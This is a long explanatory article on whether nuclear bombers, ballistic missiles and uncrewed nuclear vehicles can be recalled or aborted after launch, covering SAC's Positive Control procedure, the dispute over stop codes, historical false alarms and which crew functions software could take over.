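# Recall, abort and retargeting of nuclear bombers, missiles and uncrewed nuclear vehicles

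## What can be stopped after launch, and what cannot

For most of the nuclear age, states have relied on aircraft and missiles to deliver nuclear weapons. Uncrewed craft that fly or swim for hours or days are a newer possibility. These delivery vehicles differ in range, speed and accuracy, and in whether an attack can be called off after launch. A bomber crew can turn back if it receives a recall order. A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes, then coasts through space to its target, and its owners cannot call it back.

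Recall means bringing a vehicle back intact after it has set out. Abort means ending the attack after launch by disarming, diverting or destroying the vehicle or its warhead; the owners lose the vehicle, but the target survives. Retargeting means changing the aim point, before launch or in flight. It does not stop an attack by itself, because the warhead still explodes somewhere, but retargeting a warhead to empty ocean has the effect of an abort. Bombers can be recalled. The Minuteman III, the US land-based missile, cannot be recalled, aborted or retargeted once it has left its silo. It has no communication equipment aboard, according to *Nuclear strategists call for bold move*, a 2017 special report in Lincoln Daily News, so no message can reach it.

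Most deployed US nuclear warheads are on ballistic missiles, which cannot be recalled after launch. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1,770 warheads are deployed: 400 on land-based missiles, roughly 970 on submarine missiles, 300 at bomber bases in the United States and about 100 tactical bombs in Europe. Excluding the tactical bombs, ballistic missiles account for about four-fifths of the total (1,370 of 1,670). Bombers can be recalled in flight, but they normally carry no nuclear weapons, so ground crews would have to load them first.

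Around 1960, during the "missile gap" years, analysts for the US National Security Council's planning board counted recall as an important advantage of the bomber. They thought it "questionable" that US doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the basis of a warning system alone. Their study is among the declassified records posted by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group.

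### Mistaken use and unauthorized use

Mistaken use is ordered by someone who has the authority but acts on false information, as when a president orders a retaliatory strike because officers have wrongly reported incoming missiles. Unauthorized use is use that nobody with authority ordered, such as a crew launching on its own initiative, a thief detonating a stolen bomb, or a technical fault firing a missile. People often confuse the two, although a safeguard against one may not protect against the other.

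The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, published in the Arms Control Association's magazine *Arms Control Today*, criticised the US practice of keeping intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready to launch while an enemy strike is still in the air. He wrote that no system existed to deal with "a mistaken or unauthorized launch". Matthew Costlow (2024) replied in the same magazine, in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, that there were many. Every launch control centre, and the aircraft that can stand in for one, can send an "inhibit launch" order to a silo. Maintenance crews have manual locks and safing pins. The Air Force runs "Unauthorized Launch Studies", in which its own people look for ways round the safeguards, and its rules for nuclear software make it much easier to inhibit a launch than to enable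 one.

Von Hippel (2024) replied in *The Author Responds* that his concern was an "authorized but mistaken launch", not an unauthorized one. He feared this because the posture leaves a president less than ten minutes to decide, and Strategic Command, the headquarters that runs US nuclear forces, would press for a launch if it believed the warning.

That reply is a little unfair to Costlow, since the sentence he quoted does say "unauthorized". But the safeguards he lists do very little about the other half of that sentence. Locks, pins and software rules protect against orders that are not genuine, and an order from a misinformed president is genuine. The inhibit command is the nearest to an exception, because a launch centre could in principle send one after a change of mind, though only while the missile is still in its silo.

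### From the president to the crew

In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. According to the Congressional Research Service, if the warning network reports an attack, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary, the country's most senior military officer and other commanders. They give an assessment and set out the options, many of which are prepared plans kept in the "football", a satchel that a military aide carries. They can advise the president, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the decision. Doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

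The president then has to prove their identity. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), the duty officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a sequence of letters, and the president gives the matching response from a laminated card. The centre then transmits the chosen option directly to the crews, together with the code that unlocks it. Missile crews open a safe and compare the code inside with the one they have received. If the two match, a land-based crew enters the target coordinates and fires, which takes two to seven minutes in all. A submarine crew needs 15 to 20 minutes, partly because two senior officers must first fetch the firing key from a separate safe. The crew of a bomber already in the air must not go on to the target without an authenticated order, the go code.

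A permissive action link is a separate lock on the weapon itself that keeps the warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. It is meant to make a bomb useless to anyone who gets hold of it in storage or in transit. It protects against unauthorized use but stops nothing after a valid unlock. If a faulty sensor deceives a president into ordering an attack, a weapon that has received the right code will still arm, and learning that the warning was false does not relock it. On missiles, the link does even less at the moment of launch. Blair and his co-authors report that technicians unlock the links on silo and submarine warheads before fitting them to the missiles. Crews ordinarily cannot launch those missiles because they lack the launch codes.

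A valid order can weaken the protection against unauthorized use. If the president chooses a limited strike, a selective code lets crews fire only particular missiles at particular targets. But a president about to board a helicopter, with communications failing, has reasons to release a universal code that unlocks every missile, so that commanders can continue alone if necessary. Blair and colleagues argue that crews and command posts could then launch without further authority until technicians had replaced the codes. Replacing them often takes a full day at a missile base and longer for submarines, some of which would need days or weeks to return to port. Blair and colleagues are judging how likely a president is to release the universal code, since no president has had to make the choice.

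### How long there is to change one's mind

President Ronald Reagan gave a well-known example of how easily people confuse the types of weapon at a press conference on 13 May 1982. A reporter asked whether he would include bombers and cruise missiles in arms talks that he wanted to begin with ballistic missiles. Reagan (1982), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that nothing was excluded, but that the missile in its silo was the most frightening because "there is no recall". He then said of weapons carried in bombers, ships and "submersibles": "They can be recalled if there has been a miscalculation."

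Taken literally, that covers the ballistic missiles aboard submarines, which nobody can recall. He may have meant the bombers and ships themselves, or only the weapons in the question. The next reporter pointed out that cruise missiles cannot be recalled either, and that they have a very short flight time. Reagan answered only the second point, saying they take "a matter of hours". Flight time depends on distance, so both could be right. At 800 km/h, a little slower than an airliner, a cruise missile needs half an hour to cover 400 km and three hours to cover 2,400 km. A longer flight gives people more time to decide on a recall, but carrying it out requires a radio link and a vehicle that can respond.

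The table's figures for ballistic missiles are published estimates. Those for bombers and uncrewed craft are calculated for a journey of 8,000 km (roughly the distance from the bomber base at Minot, North Dakota, to Moscow), at 800 km/h by air. Real routes would be longer.

| Vehicle | Rough time to target | Last moment a human can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed bomber with bombs | 10 hours (arithmetic) | Bomb release, if the order reaches the crew |
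| Crewed bomber with cruise missiles | 7 hours to a release point 2,400 km out, then 3 hours for the missile (arithmetic); "a matter of hours" for the missile (Reagan) | Missile release, 3 hours before impact in this example |
| Land-based missile | About 30 minutes between Russia and the United States (Congressional Research Service) | Ignition, 2 to 7 minutes into the crew's procedure (Blair and colleagues) |
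| Submarine missile | About 15 minutes from waters near the target (Congressional Research Service) | Ignition, 15 to 20 minutes into the crew's procedure (Blair and colleagues) |
| Long-range uncrewed craft | 10 hours by air; more than 3 days under water at 100 km/h (arithmetic) | Depends on the design: launch, if the craft has no receiver; otherwise the last point at which an order can reach it and take effect |

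A bomber carrying cruise missiles (second row) can be recalled like any other bomber until its crew releases them, which may happen thousands of kilometres from the target. After that, recalling the aircraft does not stop the missiles. The last chance to stop a ballistic missile is before ignition. A coded signal to destroy it in flight, known as postlaunch destruct, would extend that chance to some point along the trajectory.

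### Why the last moment matters

Silo missiles sit in fixed locations that an enemy knows. As Soviet missiles improved, the United States put its own on high alert so that crews could launch them on warning of an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020) traces this to the half-hour flight time of missiles from Russia. The pressure to launch early is therefore greatest for silo missiles, which nobody can recall. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis at much less risk, because taking off does not commit them to an attack.

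Suppose that sensors wrongly report a mass launch from Russia at minute 0, with warheads due at minute 30. Some analysts estimate that, after allowing time to assess the warning and launch the missiles, the president has less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. A 1975 RAND report collected by the National Security Archive put Minuteman missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision, so if the order goes out at minute 15, they are there by about minute 22. At minute 30 no warheads land, and the command centre knows that the warning was false. The American missiles still have about twenty minutes to fly, but they cannot be recalled. A bomber that took off at the first alarm has covered 400 km of its 8,000 km route, and its crew can still turn back.

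False warnings have happened on both sides, during the Cold War and since. The best-known American case occurred on 9 November 1979 at NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attack on North America. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that launching in response to such an alarm would start a war that could end civilization "based on a mistake".

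Defenders of prompt launch dispute that the danger is so great. The United States requires agreement between two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared satellites, before it reports an attack to the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear command and control. Some analysts add that a president may always wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack when nothing else pointed to one. Reagan signed a directive saying that the country should not irrevocably "rely on" launch on warning, while leaving Soviet planners unsure. Costlow argues that prompt launch strengthens deterrence because an attacker who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to try. Critics, including Nuclear Watch New Mexico in *A Cheaper Nuclear Sponge*, reply that the submarines at sea and the dispersed bombers could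 retaliate anyway, so there is no need to launch the missiles quickly.

Much of this dispute is about how likely a president is to give a mistaken order, and experience offers little help because no president has yet launched on a false alarm. The two-sensor rule and the freedom to wait make a mistaken order less likely. Neither helps after launch, so a mistaken order to fire a weapon that cannot be recalled has to be caught in the minutes before ignition.

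### Uncrewed, automated, autonomous

Uncrewed nuclear vehicles are already in service. Every ballistic missile is uncrewed, and so is every cruise missile, which is in effect a small jet aircraft that flies once. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2024*, counted 46 US B-52 bombers equipped for the nuclear AGM-86B cruise missile, and a successor missile is being developed for the B-52 and the new B-21. The bomber's crew flies to the launch point, and the missile flies the rest of the way uncrewed.

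An uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard, whether a person or a machine steers it. Under remote control, a person elsewhere steers the vehicle over a radio link and sees, with some delay, what it is doing. A pre-programmed vehicle follows instructions that people fixed before launch, such as its route, height and aim point. It may correct its course by comparing the ground below with a stored map, but it does not choose a different task. An autonomous vehicle carries out its mission without continuous human direction and chooses among courses of action as conditions change, for instance by picking a new route around a previously unknown radar. The boundaries are blurred, and one craft may use all three methods on a single flight.

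Public argument about nuclear weapons and autonomy mostly concerns whether a machine might authorize a launch. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the actions critical to the president's decisions to begin and end nuclear use. A country could fully keep that promise at launch and still send off a vehicle that no human could contact afterwards.

Whether an uncrewed vehicle can be stopped after launch depends on more than how it is steered. An operator can turn back a remotely controlled craft while the link holds, but if the link fails, the craft does whatever its designers programmed it to do without one. A pre-programmed craft can also be recalled if it has a receiver, a way to authenticate the order, an instruction to obey it and enough fuel to return. An autonomous craft without a receiver, however sophisticated, can no more be recalled than a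 Minuteman missile, and its journey lasts much longer.

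## How a crewed bomber is held back and turned round

A bomber crew can fly towards a target for hours before anyone has decided to attack it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force based a launch procedure on this, first called Fail Safe and later Positive Control. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and later its land-based missiles, trained its crews to follow the procedure.

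SAC needed the procedure because its bombers would have little warning of an attack. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test, and the Air Force estimated that its bomber bases would get about 15 minutes' warning of a missile strike. According to TIME's 1958 article *Fail Safe*, SAC set out to cut the time its bombers needed to get moving from two hours to 15 minutes, and some crews were airborne seven minutes after the alarm. SAC's official history, *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), dates ground alert from 1 October 1957. That year 11 per cent of SAC's 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers stood loaded and ready. The share reached a third in 1960 and half in July 1961.

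Fifteen minutes was often too short to tell a real attack from a false one. If SAC waited for certainty, it might lose its bombers on the ground, but if it launched them with orders to attack, a false alarm would start a war.

### The memorandum of March 1958

The Air Force chief of staff set out a way round this in a top-secret paper to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. The State Department's Office of the Historian later published it as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. (He wrote it no earlier than 1 March 1958, because he refers to an order he gave that day, although one online copy is dated 1956.) He complained that the warning system was marginal, the government had no quick way of reaching a decision, and nobody had authority to launch the alert force. He proposed briefing crews before take-off to turn for home at a set point on the route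 unless they had received the "go" word.

SAC had spent several months testing whether it could pass that word to bombers in flight, and had reached 95% of the aircraft tested. The chief of staff expected the figure to be close to 100% soon. He also told the Joint Chiefs that he had already instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert force this way automatically in a defense emergency.

He expected the next generation of warning radars to pick up false targets, so at first nobody would be able to confirm an attack. In those minutes the United States would not want to fire missiles that "could not be turned back". But he argued that it could launch its bombers and protect part of the retaliatory force "without the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. He was too confident, since armed bombers can crash and Soviet commanders might have misread their approach.

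President Dwight Eisenhower approved SAC's proposals for Positive Control in 1958, according to the historian William Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*.

### From alert to bomb release

SAC ran the procedure with short coded messages, each standing for a fixed set of actions. In 2019 the National Security Archive published a checklist of these messages that a SAC wing at Forbes Air Force Base, Kansas, used in September 1964. SAC used "Blue Dot" messages to prepare the force, for instance by raising its readiness, and "Red Dot" messages to launch it and order it to attack.

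When the klaxon sounded at a base on ground alert, the crew ran to the bomber, started the engines and decoded the message on the command post's radio frequency. It might be a Blue Dot message, telling them to shut the engines down and wait in their seats, or a Red Dot message, telling them to take off. The table lists the Red Dot messages whose meanings are given or guessed in the Archive's commentary.

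| Message | Order | Effect on the bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Red Dot 1 | Launch the bombers on daily alert | They fly to their turn-back points and no further |
| Red Dot 2 | Launch the bombers that crews have recently made ready | The same |
| Red Dot 3 | Launch all bombers and tankers together, reserves included | The same |
| Red Dot 4 | Attack | Bombers at their turn-back points go on to their targets; missile crews fire |
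| Red Dot 6 | Perhaps a placeholder for some contingency | Unknown |
| Red Dot 7 | "Strike Execution Big Jump", perhaps an order to terminate | Unknown |

The first three messages gave a crew permission to take off and fly to the turn-back point. According to Burr, these points were in the Arctic, not far from Soviet territory. Bombers flew alone to separate points and would have reached them at different times. Jay Lacklen, a former B-52 pilot, recalls in his article *Nuclear War* that the tanker crews who refuelled the bombers on the way also received the go codes.

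Accounts differ on what the crew did at the turn-back point. According to the 1958 memorandum, a bomber that had not received the go word went home. According to the Archive's commentary on the 1964 checklist, it circled until the order to attack arrived, and according to Burr, it circled until it was ordered either to attack or to return. The circling was probably a pause before the bomber turned for home without a further message, because no aircraft can circle for ever. Burr (2010) describes an Air Force film of 1963–64, *SAC Command Post*, in which pilots return to base if no "go" message reaches them.

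Circling also had a diplomatic use. In a crisis that built up slowly, SAC expected Soviet leaders to see the bombers waiting and draw back.

If the go code came, the crew had to establish that it was genuine. According to TIME's 1958 report *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, they checked the order with their base, ran several cross-checks on the message and the radio frequency to guard against a decoy, and then waited for a second, confirming order. In the Air Force film, no crew member can act alone, beginning with the steps that authenticate the order. TIME reported that if the president was out of action, a group of top officials in Washington could give the final order.

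SAC adapted the method for bombers that were already in the air when a crisis began. From September to December 1958, in a test called Head Start, it kept B-52s from Loring Air Force Base in Maine continuously in the air. Eisenhower did not let them carry nuclear weapons until mid-October. SAC headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and one worded as "no test" would have committed them to combat. Hearing the routine messages regularly also let a crew know that its receiver worked.

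A crew with a confirmed order could arm the weapons after passing the turn-back point and fly on to release them. SAC's rules forbade arming them any earlier, but Don Clawson, who flew B-52s in those years, wrote in a memoir cited by Burr that the aircraft had no electronic interlock to keep a crew from arming and dropping its bombs.

If SAC sent Red Dot 4 as its first message, as it presumably would have done after a surprise attack, the bombers took off with the order to attack and flew to their targets with no turn-back point. The turn-back point protected against a mistake only when the government launched the bombers before deciding whether to attack.

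### Why silence had to mean return

Under Positive Control, a bomber crew turned back if it heard nothing, so it did not need a recall message. A broken radio, a jammed frequency or a wrecked command post would have had the same result. TIME compared this to the dead man's throttle on a locomotive, a pedal or lever that the driver must keep pressing, so that the train stops if the driver dies.

In the test, about 95% of aircraft received the go word. In a war, the one in twenty that missed it would have turned for home with their bombs aboard. That would have weakened the attack by a twentieth without sending any bomber to a target by mistake. If crews had been under orders to attack unless told to return, then with the same radios one bomber in twenty would have flown on to its target after a false alarm.

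The military drawback was that an enemy able to cut SAC's communications could turn its bombers round without firing at them. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC from 1957 to 1964, liked to say that without communications "all I command is my desk". *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Defense Department, reports that the effort to build the communications and data processing SAC needed in the late 1950s met with "endless problems and failures". From 3 February 1961 SAC kept a command aircraft, Looking Glass, in the air at all times, with a general aboard who could take over if an attack destroyed the underground headquarters near Omaha.

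The rule also relied on crews to obey it, and at least one commander was not sure that his would. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans in the early 1960s for the research organization RAND, told The Real News Network about visiting a small base at Kunsan in South Korea. The base had ten single-seat aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and was so close to Communist territory that its commander had orders never to launch them on Positive Control. The commander said he would launch them anyway if he thought they were in danger. Ellsberg asked what the pilots would do if the alarm was false and no order reached them. The commander thought they would come back, "most of them", and added that if one went on to a target the rest might as well follow. This is one officer's remark, retold decades later, about fighter-type aircraft with no second crew member to object. Still, it shows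 the limit of the chief of staff's claim that the whole force would turn back. SAC could test whether its radios passed the go word, but no exercise could fully reproduce how a pilot would think if he believed his base had been destroyed.

### Calling bombers back after the go code

A crew without the go code would turn back at its turn-back point anyway, so a recall message only made it turn back sooner. TIME thought it overwhelmingly likely that SAC would recall an alert force well before it reached those points. Once a crew had authenticated the go code, it had a valid order to attack and would carry it out if it heard nothing more. Stopping the attack then depended on a second message getting through and on the crew believing it.

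Public accounts disagree about whether SAC could recall bombers after ordering them to attack. TIME reported in 1958 that SAC could reverse the order and call the aircraft home at any moment before the bombs dropped. But Ellsberg wrote in *The Doomsday Machine*, as summarized in The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018), that SAC had no authenticated way to stop bombers that had passed their turn-back points with orders to attack. Some of them needed up to 12 hours to reach their targets. Crews had instructions to ignore any unauthenticated order to stand down.

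Air Force officers gave Ellsberg two reasons for not having a stop code. The first was that the Soviet Union might learn the code and use it to send the whole force home. This was a real difficulty, because a stolen stop code could have saved Moscow from the attack, while a stolen go code would have been of no use to it. The second, which Ellsberg thought was the real reason, was distrust of the president. Officers feared that he might lose his nerve or accept a Soviet surrender in the hours before the bombers arrived. If Ellsberg was right, they left out a stop code to make the decision to attack irrevocable, whereas the turn-back point was meant to keep it reversible.

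Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later studied nuclear command, told The Diplomat that Ellsberg might be right about the late 1950s but was wrong about most of the period. For much of the 1960s and afterwards, he said, SAC had sealed codes for terminating an attack and could use them to recall bombers that had passed their turn-back points. At each change of crew, he had checked these codes and the codes for launching an attack for signs of tampering.

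Blair's testimony is first-hand, but he handled codes at a missile post, not on a bomber. It is good evidence that SAC issued termination codes, but his claim that bomber crews carried matching codes and would have obeyed them rests on his general knowledge of the system. The 1964 checklist adds little, because the Archive's commentary gives "terminate" only as a possible meaning of Red Dot 7, and "Strike Execution Big Jump" sounds more like an attack than a cancellation. The two men may well have been describing different years, with no usable stop order in the late 1950s and a sealed termination code at some point in the 1960s. If so, TIME's assurance was wrong when the magazine printed it.

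Neither Ellsberg nor Blair estimated how reliable a termination message would have been. SAC's 95% figure from 1958 cannot be used as an estimate because it comes from messages sent to aircraft on peacetime tests. A termination message would have had to reach bombers on their way to their targets, possibly through jamming and radio disruption from nuclear explosions, and any bomber that missed it would have gone on to attack.

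### The Soviet complaint

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council for urgent measures to end flights by nuclear-armed American aircraft towards its frontiers. TIME traced the Soviet campaign to an article in which Frank Bartholomew, president of the news agency United Press, had described an imaginary SAC mission. The magazine reported that the American denial was based on the fact that SAC's bombers scrambled constantly, on tests and real alerts, but none had ever flown as far as its turn-back point in response to an unidentified radar echo.

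The UN Security Council voted on 2 May, and its *Security Council Official Records* (1958) give both sides' arguments. The United States had proposed an international inspection zone in the Arctic to guard against surprise attack. Ten members voted for it, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Soviet draft called on the United States to stop sending nuclear-armed aircraft towards other states' frontiers as a threat or a display of force. It lost by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining. Henry Cabot Lodge, for the United States, said that the Soviet Union wanted to keep American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". Arkady Sobolev, for the Soviet Union, replied that the American proposal was propaganda and that only an end to the flights could prevent a spontaneous nuclear war.

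Lodge's argument had some merit, since the alert force was meant to take off before missiles arrived. But Sobolev had found a gap in the chief of staff's reasoning, because Positive Control governed American crews and could not prevent Soviet commanders from reacting to them. On radar, a bomber flying to its turn-back point looks the same as one flying to Moscow. Soviet officers who feared an attack could have launched their own bombers or missiles before the American aircraft had any reason to turn. The inspection zone might have eased that fear somewhat by letting each side watch the other's Arctic bases. The turn-back rule could do so only if Soviet leaders trusted it.

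### The argument over *Fail-Safe*

The public argument about Positive Control came to centre on *Fail-Safe* (1962), a novel by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler. In the novel, an airliner strays off course, American radar crews take it for a possible attack, and bombers fly to their turn-back points. A component burns out in a machine at SAC headquarters, the machine sends one squadron a false go signal, and six bombers head for Moscow. To prove that the attack was a mistake and avert a wider war, the president has New York destroyed in exchange. Burdick and Wheeler wrote in their introduction that the laws of probability made an accident of this kind certain eventually.

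TIME's *Fact and Fiction* attacked Burdick and Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* as false and cruel. The magazine reported that SAC had no machine like the one that fails in the story, and no "black box" in the cockpit to receive a signal from one. To attack, each pilot needed a spoken order in code, which several levels of command had to authenticate. If communications failed, the bombers came home. TIME concluded that the novel had reversed the real principle. It quoted the philosopher Sidney Hook, who wrote *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* in reply to the novel. Hook called the book "intellectually scandalous" and "morally objectionable", and thought it exaggerated the risks of defending freedom while playing down the greater danger facing the country.

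TIME was right about the machinery, but one of its arguments doesn't answer the novel. The turn-back rule covers the case where no order arrives, whereas the fault in the novel produces a false order. Bombers that come home when they hear nothing will still attack if they receive something that looks like the go code. The spoken codes and repeated checks that TIME also cites do answer the novel, because a burnt-out part cannot produce an authenticated message. Neither the novel's fault nor TIME's answer to it deals with mistaken use, in which the go code would be genuine.

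Eisenhower had approved instructions in 1959 that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons in some circumstances without asking him again, so TIME's further statement that only a presidential order could release the codes was incomplete. Blair told The Diplomat that every president up to Reagan had given generals and admirals such authority in case an attack destroyed Washington. Burr points out that *SAC Command Post*, the Air Force's film answering its critics, also omits this. It is unclear why the Air Force never showed the film to the public.

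### Where recall ends

Even if a termination message always got through, it would be useful only until the crew released the weapon. Crews release a bomb at most minutes before it explodes, but in the earlier 8,000 km example they release the cruise missiles three hours before the explosion.

American practice has moved towards the earlier limit. The B-52 used to carry both cruise missiles and gravity bombs, which fall to their target without an engine. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces, reports in *B-52 Bomber No Longer Delivers Nuclear Gravity Bombs* that Strategic Command has apparently assigned it no gravity bombs since at least 2010. The Energy Department's 2017 budget request still listed the B-52 as a carrier of two types of bomb, but the 2018 request listed only the B-2 stealth bomber. Kristensen thinks planners no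 longer expect the B-52 to get through modern air defences, so it now carries cruise missiles that its crew can launch from well outside them.

Launching missiles from a distance protects the crew but shortens the time in which anyone can call off the attack. This limit applies to each weapon separately. A bomber that has launched one missile can still turn round with the rest, so a late order may save some of the targets.

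### What remains since 1991

US bombers no longer stand ready to take off on warning. SAC ended its airborne alert after a nuclear-armed B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. Ground alert lasted until 28 September 1991, when General George Butler, SAC's last commander, and his staff supervised the stand-down of the bombers and tankers, along with the older Minuteman II missiles. SAC closed soon afterwards, and the new Strategic Command took over planning nuclear operations.

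During the 1970s and 1980s the Joint Chiefs replaced the Red Dot orders with messages tied to particular attack plans. Orders now go out as Emergency Action Messages, a term also used in the Federation of American Scientists' study of launch authority, *All the King's Weapons* (2025). A U.S. Air Force budget document for 2016 describes the main network that carries these messages to bombers, tankers and ICBM crews in peacetime. The network was not designed to survive an attack, and by then some of its equipment could not be repaired because manufacturers had stopped making the parts. The current turn-back points and codes are secret, including any code for terminating an attack.

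A bomber still needs an authenticated order before it goes on to its target, but this safeguard would now help in fewer circumstances. In 1958 the chief of staff could propose launching the bombers on a doubtful warning and holding back the missiles until the facts were clear. Today the bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons, so a president facing a sudden alarm would have that choice only if they had already been put back on alert.

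## What a crew on board adds, what it costs and what software could replace

Positive Control depended on the people in the aircraft. On the way to the turn-back point, a bomber crew flew and navigated, dealt with faults, listened for messages and checked that they were genuine. Crew members could also notice that an order made no sense and, in principle, refuse it. SAC's procedures required them to act together to release a weapon. Designers of an uncrewed nuclear-armed aircraft have to give each of these jobs to software or to people on the ground, or do without it.

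Some of the crew's jobs suit software much better than others. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky: mistakes do little harm, industry already does something similar, people have time to review the output, the output can be checked against a known right answer, the rest of the system works without the AI, and something limits the damage if the AI fails. Lin writes about the nuclear enterprise in general and hardly mentions cockpits, but his conditions fit the crew's jobs well enough.

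### Flying, navigating and handling faults

Flying and navigating meet several of Lin's conditions. Airlines have long used autopilots, and instruments can check whether an aircraft's computed position is correct. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, count airline autopilots among the rule-based systems that often improve reliability in predictable settings. By 2019, uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80 hours at a stretch, twice as long as the longest B-2 mission, and crews tire well before 80 hours. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A Hard Day's Night*, a B-52 navigator describes a 27-hour working day on an airborne alert flight in January 1966, which began as his crew was finishing five days on ground alert.

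Navigation errors could be dangerous in themselves. On 23 August 1962 the crew of a nuclear-armed B-52 on airborne alert flew 20 degrees too far north and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace near Wrangel Island. American officers believed Soviet interceptors with a 400-mile range were based there. This account comes from a list of mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group. The list follows Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* where sources differ. SAC decided to move the route but had not issued the orders by October, so its bombers flew the old one round the clock throughout the Cuban missile crisis.

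Software would probably have avoided that error. Crews in 1962 had few ways to check their position over the Arctic Ocean. That October, a U-2 spy plane pilot navigating by sextant near the North Pole strayed over Siberia because the northern lights had spoiled his readings. Satellite and inertial navigation have largely solved this problem, although an enemy can jam satellite signals.

Handling faults is harder to automate. Software can deal with the failures that engineers have anticipated. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based systems often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee, whereas a crew can improvise. In the crashes of armed B-52s described below, crews improvised and still lost the aircraft, but a list of crashes leaves out the flights that crews saved. Nobody has shown publicly that newer, learning-based systems could be trusted with unforeseen failures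 on a nuclear flight, and such emergencies are so rare that there would be little to test them on.

### Checking that the order is genuine

An uncrewed aircraft could check a go code much as a permissive action link already checks a code on the weapon, and it might do this better than people. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list describes a practical joke, reported in 1971, in which a missile crew recorded a launch message and played it to the next crew on duty. The second crew took it for a real order, although they could not have launched without confirmation from outside the silo. A receiver that accepts each code only once would have rejected the recording.

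Software would accept an order sent with a stolen code, whereas a crew might question an order to attack when there had been no sign of war. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an uncrewed aircraft also has no one aboard who could physically disable a system that hackers had taken over. Removing the radio link would close some routes to an attacker but make recall impossible, and malicious software could still get in through the equipment that ground staff use for maintenance.

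### Noticing that something is wrong

A crew would guard against mistaken use if it could recognise that a genuine order had been given in error. No false alarm has led to a go code, but several have sent crews to their aircraft, and these show how crews respond to orders based on bad information.

At 8:50 a.m. on 9 November 1979, an exercise tape running on the live computer system caused displays at four American command centres to show a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft to prepare for take-off, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and the president's emergency command post took off without him. NORAD checked its radars and satellites, which had detected no missiles, and the officers ended their emergency conference after six minutes. Kimball (2019), in *Arms Control Today*, counts three more malfunctions that set off the warning system within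 months.

The best-documented of these began on 3 June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs it from declassified papers and a Senate report. At 02:25 SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later 200. According to the Senate report, SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Two minutes after the first reading, SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered all alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later. SAC's display cleared, and at about 02:29 SAC told the crews to shut down the engines but stay aboard. False readings then reappeared at SAC and the Pentagon, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC ended its alert at 02:58.

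NORAD returned to the same computer configuration to try to reproduce the error. It recurred on 6 June, and SAC sounded the klaxon again. The crews started their engines a second time, although by then the command centres knew that the system was producing false messages. Within four minutes NORAD formally declared that there was no attack, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes. The cause was a 47-cent computer chip that inserted the digit 2 into messages that normally reported zero missiles.

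Bomber crews do not question the order in any of these accounts, and they had little basis for doing so. They had the klaxon and a coded message, while SAC's controllers had NORAD's analysis and a direct feed from some of the satellites and radars. After the June alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter in a memorandum, which TIME published decades later, that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. For the bombers, that assurance depended on officers at headquarters and on crews being able to shut down their engines as easily as they started them.

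A crew's knowledge can mislead it. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at nearby bases. At Volk Field, Wisconsin, because of a wiring mistake, the alarm set off the take-off signal for F-106A interceptors carrying nuclear weapons. Commanders held no drills at that level of readiness, so the pilots concluded that a third world war was under way. Volk Field contacted Duluth and learned of the error as the aircraft were starting down the runway, and someone drove a car out from the command centre to signal them to stop.

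Much the same happened on 25 October 1973, when mechanics repairing a klaxon at an air base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm for the whole base. B-52 crews started their engines, and it was the duty officer who realised the alarm was false.

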